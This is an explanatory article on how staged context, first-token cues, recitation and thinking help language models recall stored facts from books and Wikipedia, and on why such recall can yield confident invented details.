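# Eliciting detailed recall from language models by supplying context in stages, and how far to trust the result

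## What it means for a language model to recall a text

A large language model is a computer system that learns from a very large amount of text and then produces text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The training text typically includes much of the public web, and often encyclopaedias and books, so a model can answer many questions about a well-known book without consulting a copy. Sometimes it fails to answer such a question but answers it correctly a few minutes later, after the conversation has reached the relevant chapter. Users can use this to their advantage by discussing the context around a detail before asking for it. However, the same context can also lead the model to confidently state details that are not in the book.

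### Tokens, weights and context

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33. If the system picks "all", it adds that word to the string and computes the probabilities again, and the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A chatbot produces its reply by repeating this process for each token, so every earlier word affects what comes next, whether the user typed it or the model generated it.

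The weights are the numbers inside the model that turn the text so far into those probabilities. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per weight, which is far too much text to store word for word. The model retains some parts of any particular book better than others.

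The context is all the text the model can see when it answers: the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and any added documents or search results. It can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A prompt changes the context but not the weights, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. So a prompt can't restore a forgotten chapter to the weights. It can only change the conditions under which they produce an answer, though that often matters a good deal.

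### Wording, substance and single facts

When people say that a model "remembers" a novel, they may mean any of three things. It may reproduce a passage word for word. It may paraphrase the substance, meaning who does what and in what order (or, for a work of philosophy, how the argument runs). Or it may supply a single fact, such as a character's middle name.

In an early, informal forum post, *Notes on ChatGPT's "memory" for strings and for events*, Benzon (2023) described three kinds of result from the September 2023 version of ChatGPT. Given "To be or not to be", ChatGPT returned Hamlet's whole soliloquy, which Benzon called word-for-word recall. Given "Johnstown flood, 1889", it produced a reasonable account of the disaster, and in a new session it produced another in different words, as seven numbered paragraphs. Benzon called this flexible recall. The third kind was no recall. ChatGPT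 produced nothing about a Dizzy Gillespie concert from the 1980s, which Benzon had described in two places that might have reached the training text. He could not inspect that text and tried each prompt only once or twice, so his notes are observations about one old system, but the categories have held up well.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar distinction in *FictionalQA*. They define verbatim memorization as reproducing a stretch of training text exactly, and factual memorization as being able to answer questions about facts the model has seen only inside documents. They had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and similar documents about invented events, so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere, and mixed these documents into further training of Llama and Gemma models. Models can learn the facts without memorizing the wording. The reverse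 also seems to happen. When the invented documents made up half or all of the training mix, instead of the usual 5 percent, the models appeared to memorize the text with no observable period in which they generalized from it. Bare lists of facts improved the models' answers least, and more varied documents worked better.

Substance is the hardest of the three to trace to its source. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking models to summarise well-known books without access to the text or the internet, and notes that the training data include summaries and discussion of such books. A model could therefore describe the plot of *Middlemarch* correctly without having been trained on the novel itself. A long passage reproduced exactly is better evidence that its wording was in the training data, although it may have come from a quotation.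 How easily a single fact can be traced depends on how widely other sources repeat it. Study guides to *Moby-Dick* routinely name Captain Ahab's ship, but most don't name an inn that the narrator walks past in chapter two.

### Encoded, recalled, recognised

Researchers distinguish between what a language model holds in its weights and what it produces. For exact text, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its output, and notes that some memorized text never appears in the output.

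For single facts, the most usable definitions come from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A fact counts as encoded, that is, stored in the weights, if the model can complete it correctly in a setting like the one in which it probably first appeared. In practice they take a Wikipedia article, cut it off just before the name or date in question, and have the model carry on. A second version keeps the same lead-in but ends on a direct question. The model answers each version eight times, and the score is

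g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

leaving out vague or missing answers. If g exceeds 0.5 on either version, the fact is encoded. Five right out of eight is enough and four is not. The researchers switch off thinking (text that the model generates for itself before its final answer) for this test, because a model that reasons its way to an answer may never have stored it. A pass is good evidence of storage. A failure is weaker evidence of absence, since the test itself may have missed a fact that another lead-in would have reached.

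Recall means producing stored information in answer to a request. Calderon and colleagues credit a model with knowing a fact only if it passes the same 0.5 threshold on all four of their questions, two asking for one part of the fact and two asking for the other. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Models encode a good deal of information that they do not produce on request, and staged prompting is meant to elicit it.

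Recognition is easier than recall and means picking out the right answer from a set of options, as in a multiple-choice test. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The terms "recognition" and "recall" come from the psychology of human memory, as does the comparison with a word on the tip of the tongue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) explicitly describes this comparison as an analogy, not a claim about shared mechanism.

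Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, found that models could recognize a sentence after fewer exposures than they needed to recall it. He trained 19 small models on sentences from recent blog posts. To test recall, he gave a model the first half of a sentence and let it write the rest. To test recognition, he checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence it had seen than to a decoy, which in some trials was the same sentence with one word changed ("duty" for "obligation"). After one exposure, most models did very well on recognition, even with the one-word decoys, but none came near perfect recall, which took most of them three exposures. The models therefore retained some trace of the exact wording before they could reproduce it. Because they had at most 13 billion parameters, the exact figures shouldn't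 be applied to current models.

### Why a fluent reconstruction can look like memory

A language model always produces a next token, even when its weights don't hold the fact being asked for. A name that the weights do hold may come out correctly. Otherwise the model produces a plausible substitute, unless training has made an answer like "I don't know" more probable at that point. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title with a year and a university, but none had the title or the year right.

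Their explanation has two parts. The first is that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. They show that if, for example, 20% of such facts appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from next-token training should get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. The second is that later training ought to teach the model to decline to answer or say that it does not know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either of these, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't. The small details of a novel are a lot like birthdays, because nothing else in the plot determines, for instance, what an inn is called.

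Wrong details can be checked against the original, but it is harder to tell when output matches the original without having come from it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that the Pythia models, a family built for research, could continue exactly for 32 tokens. They call one category reconstruction, in which a model completes a pattern it has learned, such as a numbered list or a book's index of chapters. A model can do this perfectly even if that particular list or index never appeared in training.

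Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that a model can continue a sequence word for word without having been trained on it. Given the start of a list of medical abbreviations, Pythia 6.9B reproduced the rest exactly. The sequence occurred only once in the training data, which suggested that the model had memorized it from a single reading. But an earlier saved copy of the model, from before training had reached that text, produced the same words, so general familiarity with how such lists go was enough to produce them.

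The same researchers found recall and general prediction mixed within a single sentence. Many models can finish the opening line of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". By disturbing the model's internal state at different points, the researchers showed that "thank" depended on the name Dursley, while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" just before it. A prompt about a Mr and Mrs Slytherin at number twenty-one produced the same ending. It seems that a model may store some of a sentence and fill in the rest from its general command of English, and the output doesn't show which words were stored. This is partly why scorers of exact recall want long matches, usually of at least 50 tokens. Plots are even easier to fill in because the wording doesn't have to match, and a model could guess that a nineteenth-century novel ends with a marriage and an inheritance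 because many do.

### Staged contextual prompting

Staged contextual prompting means building up related context over several steps before asking a model for a detail. The following example is invented, but the details of the novel are real. A user begins by asking a chatbot for the name of the first inn that Ishmael passes in New Bedford in *Moby-Dick*. The chatbot answers the Spouter-Inn, the best-known inn in the book and the one where Ishmael ends up sleeping. The user then starts again, first asking how Ishmael comes to be stuck in New Bedford. The chatbot explains that he missed the boat to Nantucket and has to wait until Monday. She then asks what the streets are like that night and how much money he has, and the chatbot describes the cold, the dark and a few pieces of silver. When she repeats her original question word for word, the chatbot correctly answers The Crossed Harpoons.

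The weights were the same on both occasions, but on the later one the text before the final question resembled the second chapter of the novel much more closely than a bare quiz question does. Benzon found something similar in 2023. He gave ChatGPT fragments of the Gettysburg Address that cut across its phrases, such as "in vain—that this", and it could not identify their source. In three cases he added that the fragment came from "a very well-known speech", and each time ChatGPT named the address. But it then got the fragment's position in the speech wrong, and the hint alone would lead many people to guess Lincoln, so it is hard to say how much of that success was memory.

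The technique concerns only what the weights hold. When a chatbot calls a search engine or a user pastes in a document, that text becomes part of the context, and the model can copy from it. Cooper gives the example of a chatbot told to repeat a book's first line, where the line is in the prompt and repeating it shows nothing about the model's memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares the two sources by using one prompt that gives only a title and author and another that supplies the full text, withholds the title and tells the model not to use prior knowledge. A summary from the first prompt can only have come from the weights. A summary from the second may still draw on them a little, since the instruction may not work and a famous book is easy to identify from its text.

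Staged prompting therefore tests recall only if search is off and the user's turns don't contain the answer. The model's own earlier turns may contain it. If the chatbot had mentioned The Crossed Harpoons while describing the streets, its final answer would have been a repetition, but it would still have recalled the name, just one turn earlier.

A user who tries this needs to check whether the context brought out more than the bare question would have, and whether what came out is true. For the first check, she has to ask the bare question in a fresh session, a new conversation that contains none of the earlier turns, and preferably more than once, because the same prompt can yield different answers. For the second, she needs the book. Suppose the chatbot had first said that it did not know, and after the two turns had named the Blue Anchor, a low tavern by the wharf with a cracked lantern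 over the door. The context would have brought out more detail, but the detail would be false, because there is no such tavern in *Moby-Dick*.

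## What a single question fails to bring out

When a model answers a plain question wrongly, its weights may lack the fact, or they may contain it but the question failed to bring it out. The difference matters to a user deciding whether to build up context, because context can't restore a missing fact, and a model pressed for one may well invent it. Two papers from 2026 try to tell the cases apart by varying the model's input. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in ten ways, and Sok and colleagues gave the model the first token of the right answer to see whether it could complete it.

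### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded this fact. In both, the model receives the article up to just before Paterson's name, and either continues the text or answers a question about it.

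Another four questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and in each pair one question is worded much like the article and the other as a user might word it. The researchers call a question direct if it asks for the name that comes later in the article (here Paterson) and reverse if it asks for the name that comes first. The last four questions repeat these as multiple choice, with four options each.

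The researchers asked each of 13 models every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with thinking off, and collected about 4.5 million answers. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and another grader based on GPT-5 gave the same grades on 98.2 percent of a sample.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two questions that include the passage, but as known only if it passes all four questions without the passage. One pass is enough for encoding because a model that fails may just have continued the sentence in some other sensible way. Chatbots often do this, so the researchers added the version that ends on a question. Knowledge requires all four passes because a user can't tell in advance which wording or direction will work.

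Combining the two tests gives each fact one of five profiles:

- Direct recall: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it with thinking off.
- Recall with thinking: the fact is encoded, but the model knows it only with thinking on.
- Recall failure: the fact is encoded, but the model doesn't know it even with thinking on.
- Encoding failure: the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- Inference without encoding: the fact is not encoded, yet the model knows it with thinking on. It may have worked the answer out from other facts or guessed well, or the passage questions may have missed a fact that was there.

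The list omits cases where a model fails both passage questions but still knows the fact with thinking off. These made up fewer than 0.5 percent of facts in every model. If the passages were bad at bringing out stored facts, such cases should have been more common.

### How much the models held but did not recall

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the 13 models.

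| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

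Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98 and 95 percent of the facts. With thinking off, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking on, 11 to 12 percent. The paper's introduction gives the first range as 25 to 33 percent, but the two models' figures, 25.8 and 33.7, fit the higher range, which appears in the paper's results section and in an August 2026 Google Research post by Calderon and colleagues. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, encoded only 92 percent of the facts and recalled fewer of them. Even so, it had encoded more than 70 percent of the facts that it didn't know with thinking on.

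The small Gemma 3 1B lacked 85 percent of the facts, so when it gets something wrong, it most likely never stored the fact. The 27B version lacked 23 percent, but its recall failures were more than twice as common because it had far more stored facts to fail on. Within this family, increasing size improved storage more than recall.

These figures apply to Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Calderon and colleagues warn that other sources may give different results, and it would be rash to assume that a model has encoded 95 percent of the minor details in a novel.

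A model might also guess the answer to a passage question without having stored it, because the passage, typically about a hundred words of an article, narrows down what can come next. To limit this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose only answers that a reader could not work out from the passage. For example, it would reject "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. Further checks by the same model cut 33,709 candidate answers to 12,031. The researchers also switched thinking off for the passage questions to limit guessing.

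These steps limit guessing but don't measure it. Measuring it would take a context-only baseline, the score a model gets from such passages without having seen the text. As a rough check, Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages and passed on only 14 percent of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But stronger models guess better, and some answers, such as a city or a type of music, are much easier to guess than a bassist's name. The 95 to 98 percent is therefore probably somewhat too high, though guessing would have to be very common to overturn the finding that the strongest models store most of these facts.

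The scoring rules also widen the gap between encoding and knowledge. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and each result were independent. It would pass at least one of the two passage questions 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four of the others only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). A third of the facts would look encoded but not known, even though the passage made no difference. Real results are not independent, since a model that misses one wording will often miss the other, so the true effect must be smaller. A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions and uses only the direct ones, which run in the same order as the article. With thinking off, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, so it still missed about one in six.

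In models trained to think, turning thinking on recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. It recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded, or 5 to 15 percent according to a caption in the paper. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored, probably because what the model writes while thinking supplies some of the missing context. The facts in the set also take only one step to state, so there is little for a model to deduce.

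### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were much more common for obscure subjects. The researchers compared facts from the fifth of articles with the most page views and the fifth with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. The gap was therefore 5 points in storage and 21 in recall. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure facts to models not having stored them, and for small models that still seems to be a large part of the explanation.

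Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It added 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro's rare facts and 11 for its popular ones.

The researchers ran 104 comparisons between questions in the article's own words and questions in everyday language, and found no significant effect of wording after correcting for the number of tests. A user who has had a wrong answer therefore probably shouldn't expect much from rewording the question. Reversing the direction of the question can matter much more.

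*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79 percent of the time. When they named those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Web pages presumably mention the son first far more often than the mother, but the researchers could not inspect the training text to check.

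The paper's main experiment controlled the order of name and description by training GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, some with the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne") and others with the name first. The model was then given a description and asked for the name. The largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7 percent of the time when training had put the description first, but never when it had put the name first. In the name-first case, it didn't even give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. Yet models can easily reverse a fact when the sentence is in their context.

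This failure to go from "A is B" to "B is A" is known as the reversal curse. It is much milder in WikiProfile. With thinking off, GPT-5 passed both reverse questions on 74 percent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9 percent for the direct questions. With thinking on, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Training probably explains the difference from the GPT-3 result. Many facts in Wikipedia also appear on other pages, sometimes in the opposite order, whereas the facts about the invented people appeared in only one order.

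In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models hold the link in both directions and can recognise the right answer but cannot produce it, which would make the reversal curse a problem of recall. Looking only at encoded facts could have favoured direct questions, since the passage questions ask for the same name as the direct ones, but the pattern was the same when they included all the facts.

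The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation, though, because the options supply the name that the model failed to produce. Asked which band Bobby Paterson helped to form, a model that sees Love and Money among the options can recall the bassist from the band, which is the order in the article. It would then choose correctly even if its weights held no link from the bassist to the band, so recognition doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact in both directions.

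Other work gives some support to this reading. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models whose training helps them answer reversed questions. These models succeeded only if training had explicitly made them predict the name that comes first, and their internal states suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which exposure to both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. It attributes the failures to the left-to-right order of training and rules out a failure to understand reversed relations as the cause.

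In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that more training text of the usual kind won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. They propose training the model on each text both forwards and backwards. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the data used for further training, and raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent.

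Someone using a chatbot can't apply either remedy, but she can get the other name into the context. To find out whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, for example, she can ask about the families of well-known actors and see whether the name comes up. This may work whether the model is failing to recall the reverse link or never stored one.

### Giving the model the first token

Sok and colleagues gave the model much less help. In their first-token cueing test, published in October 2026, they placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. If the answer is "Leonardo da Vinci" and its first token is "Leon", the model has to supply the rest. They compared the result with the model's answer to the same question without the cue.

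The tests covered 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. These are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026. The questions came from three public English sets of trivia and search questions. The main results leave out about a tenth of the questions because their whole answer is a single token, which the cue would reveal.

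For answers of two or more tokens, the cue corrected between 22 percent (Gemma 3 270M) and 49 percent (Llama 3.2 3B) of a model's errors. The share was between 40 and 50 percent in 13 of the 16 models. Llama 3.1 70B got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong, and the cue corrected 47 percent of these errors but made 4 percent of the right answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them in all but the smallest models.

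The first token matters so much because it narrows what can follow. Once a model has written "Leon", few continuations make sense, whereas before that it may be choosing among many names. Llama 3.1 8B was most uncertain at the first token of its answers, and its uncertainty there predicted whether an answer would be right almost as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer. Supplying the first token alone corrected more of its errors than all longer openings combined.

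In about two-fifths of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the model rated the right first token as likely but produced a different one. The cue corrected about half of these errors. Across all 16 models, the cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the thousandth.

Three controls tested whether any opening would have done as well:

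- A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 23 points on average.
- A plausible but wrong token, taken from the model's own likely choices, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by 7 to 15 points. On the same questions the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points.
- The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point.

The gain therefore depends on the cue being right. The second control shows that a model will often complete a wrong start as readily as a right one, so a mistaken hint from the user can replace a correct answer with a false one.

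None of this shows that the model had stored the answers it completed, because the correct first token is itself a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P might guess Paris without knowing anything about the Games. Sok and colleagues' results in other languages suggest that such hints explain part of the improvement. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the cue raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 9 points, compared with 20 in English.

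One of their replies is that if the cue worked by giving answers away, it should help most when its token begins only one answer in the whole set. They checked this on questions where the right start was not among the model's likely tokens, comparing the cue with the best result those tokens could have produced. The cue did better by about 8 points when its token began a single answer, and by 10 to 16 points when between 2 and 20 answers shared it. So the model must have been using the question as well as the cue, although it might have used the question to make a good guess.

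Another reply relies on thinking. The researchers let Llama 3.1 8B and 70B reason through each question 16 times without a cue. For the 8B model, at least one attempt was right for 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. The researchers treat this as a sign that the model had encoded the facts, and attribute the criterion to Calderon and colleagues, whose test is stricter. Calderon and colleagues test for encoding with thinking switched off, and count a fact as known with thinking only if most of the graded answers are right. One success in 16 could be luck. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, which have no special training in thinking, to reason step by step, the right answer became more likely to appear at least once but less likely to appear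 consistently, a pattern that more varied guessing would also produce.

The most direct reply is an experiment the researchers call the crossed-cue control. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had rated the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions where the correct token was not among those it rated likely. If the cue were only a hint, the model should have treated both tokens alike.

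The two cues made the model abandon its original answer about equally often, so a change of answer is weak evidence of what the model has stored. But all four models in the experiment were more confident in their continuation after the right start than after the other cue on 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that the weights often hold some trace of the right answer, but the preference is too weak to show that any particular answer a cue brings out is correct.

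First-token cueing can't be used to get better answers, because whoever supplies the token must already know the answer. The researchers tried to get around this by having Llama 3.1 8B complete 36 answers to each question, one starting with each letter and digit, and picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The 36 included a correct answer for 64 percent of the questions, but accuracy rose only from 50 to 52 percent. When the model's own first character was wrong, it usually continued the right character more confidently than most of the alternatives, but more confidently than its own wrong choice in only 40 percent of cases. The model therefore needs outside help to correct its first character. A user who doesn't know the answer can't supply its opening letters, but she may know a good deal about the fact's setting.

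## Asking the model to write down related facts first

A user who knows little about the setting of a fact can ask the model to describe that setting first. The description becomes part of the context and may make the fact easier to recall. A model with thinking switched on often does this without being asked, which may be how thinking recovers many facts that the model has encoded but doesn't recall directly. The risk is that the model builds its context from unchecked statements.

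### Recitation

An early version of the method is recitation, in which the model writes out a passage on the subject from memory and then uses it to answer the question. Sun, Wang and colleagues explain the idea in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2023) with the example of a student who is asked for the tenth decimal of π in a closed-book exam. Few textbooks contain the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but many print the number as 3.1415926535, and a student who has learned those digits can write them out and count along. Similarly, a model's training text may include an article that states a fact but never present that fact as the answer to a quiz question.

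The researchers, who first posted the work in October 2022, showed the model a few sample questions, each with a passage and an answer, so that it would write its own passage for a new question. The model wrote 20 passages and answered from each one, and the researchers took the most common answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this raised the share of exactly right answers from 26 to 29 percent for PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, and from 31 to 36 percent for OpenAI's Codex. Both models are long out of date. The comparison also favoured writing passages first, because the models answered 20 times that way but only once without it. But voting alone probably explains little of the gain. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vote over 32 direct answers barely improved on a single one for three later open models.

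The recited passages were the weak point. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* reports results for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, on the trivia set TriviaQA. When a passage contained the right answer, UL2 gave it 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when the passage lacked it. But only about four passages in ten contained the answer. On Natural Questions, UL2 was right 14 percent of the time using its own passages and 41 percent when the researchers supplied the correct one.

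Recitation still works on somewhat newer models. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. On TriviaQA, recitation raised accuracy from 50.9 to 58.5 percent, while the model's built-in thinking raised it to 60.1. On Natural Questions, recitation did slightly better than thinking. Every prompt also included up to ten retrieved facts, so the test didn't measure memory alone, although the researchers had removed any facts that contained the answer.

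The same researchers trained one model to write linking facts, rewarding it when a second, unchanged model given those facts answered correctly. In another language model's assessment, over 80 percent of the added facts could not have come from the retrieved ones, and more than half were facts that direct questions had failed to bring out. This reward might also teach the first model to include its best guess at the answer among the facts, so a better final score doesn't by itself show that the related facts caused the improvement.

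### Starting from the beginning of a passage

Sequential access means reading stored data in order from the start, while random access means going straight to any point. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do both with text they have memorised. They trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, on 440 Wikipedia passages, each with a title or number, and tested it on 40 of them. Given a title, the model reproduced the whole passage word for word 85 percent of the time. When asked for one numbered sentence from the passage, it was right only 34.5 percent of the time, and most of the sentences it got right were opening sentences.

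The model had the later sentences in its weights, but it could recall them reliably only by reciting the earlier ones first. When it recited the whole passage and then gave the requested sentence, it was right 98.5 percent of the time. Once the passage is in the context, the model can copy from any part of it.

Recitation also helped with questions about the passages. With the title of the right passage, the model gave exactly the right answer to 26.7 percent of questions, or 59.7 percent if it recited the passage first. With the real passage in the prompt, it reached 73.7 percent. When the title was for an unrelated passage, recitation lowered accuracy from 20.7 to 16.0 percent. So the recited text has to be relevant, and reciting the wrong passage may be worse than answering directly.

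The difficulty seems to come from the order in which a model learns a text. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of each passage during training, the model could produce any of them on request. Training it on more copies in the original order didn't help. They found the same weakness in Qwen1.5 4B and Llama 2 7B but tested nothing larger, so the result may not hold for current models. The weakness may also be milder for famous passages, since other writers quote sentences from the middle of them.

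A user who wants a detail from a text can ask for the passage from its start. To get the third line of a stanza, for example, she can ask for the stanza from its first line. A model is less likely to have memorized a whole novel word for word, but she can still ask for a chapter's events in order and look for the detail in the account. Zhu and colleagues tested only exact wording, so it is a guess that this approach also works for plot.

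### Passing the facts to a second session

Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, proposed collecting the facts in one chat session and asking the question in another. In the first session, the user gives the model the question, asks it to "list specific facts that seem most relevant to answering the question", and tells it not to answer. The user then opens a new session, pastes in the list as facts relevant to the question, and asks the question. In an ordinary chat, the list would stay in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. The researchers used two sessions because models seemed to trust what a user tells them more than their own earlier output.

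The two-session method was tested on Phi-3, Aya 23 and Command R, three open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. On 100 two-choice questions about what everyday objects are made of, it averaged 68 percent. Listing the facts and then answering within one session averaged 60 percent when the user sent two messages and 66 percent when one message contained both requests. Each model's score had an error of about 5 points either way, and most of the gap between 68 and 60 came from Command R. On 200 questions from each of three published sets, the two-session method beat the best single-session version by 0.3 to 1.5 points. On one of those sets, every model scored exactly the same with the two-session method as when asked directly.

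These gains are too small and uncertain to justify the extra work. A better reason to use two sessions is that the user can correct the list before pasting it into the second. Careful correction matters because, if models do rely more on a user's statements, they will also rely more on any false fact she pastes in.

### The same model with and without thinking

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most detailed account of why this procedure helps. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let the user switch thinking on or off. The weights are the same either way, so any difference in the answers comes from the text the model writes first. With search off, the models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard but mostly simple factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates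 such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

The researchers collected 100 answers to each question in each mode and scored them by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n collected answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. Take a question that a model gets right 5 times in 100. Its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 5 percent, but its pass@10 is about 42 percent. The score therefore shows which answers a model can produce at all, even if it rarely does.

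Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew with k. It nearly doubled some scores, including Qwen3-32B's on SimpleQA-Verified. The researchers conclude that thinking brings out answers that the models effectively can't reach without it. That may be too strong, since an answer that doesn't turn up in 100 attempts may still turn up in 300. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after training for better recall, and found that the original models could usually produce the newly recalled facts within 256 attempts.

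A high pass@k also doesn't mean the user gets the right answer. Someone who receives ten different names, only one of them correct, still has to find out which one it is. More varied guessing can also raise the score, although Gekhman and colleagues limited this effect on EntityQuestions by choosing questions with many possible answers.

Switching thinking off may not fully stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which compares six models, reports that the switch mostly worked for yes-or-no questions, but that the models still wrote out more of their reasoning when a question was open-ended. If that happened here, the answers given with thinking off also benefited from some reasoning, and the true effect of thinking is larger than the measured one.

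Results on SimpleQA-Verified suggest that thinking helps mostly by improving recall, rather than by splitting hard questions into steps. Of the questions, 90 percent need only one fact, and thinking helped no more on the rest, though there were too few complex questions to settle the matter.

### Filler text and related facts

Part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model performs new computation for each token and can use the results in later ones, so a longer text before the answer allows more computation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 0.206 with thinking off to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

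To check whether the model was simply better practised at answering with thinking on, the researchers also tried the phrase just once. It helped less than the repeated version, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped more as it grew to about 2,048 tokens, but the benefit shrank beyond 4,000 tokens. No length of filler matched real thinking across the range of k.

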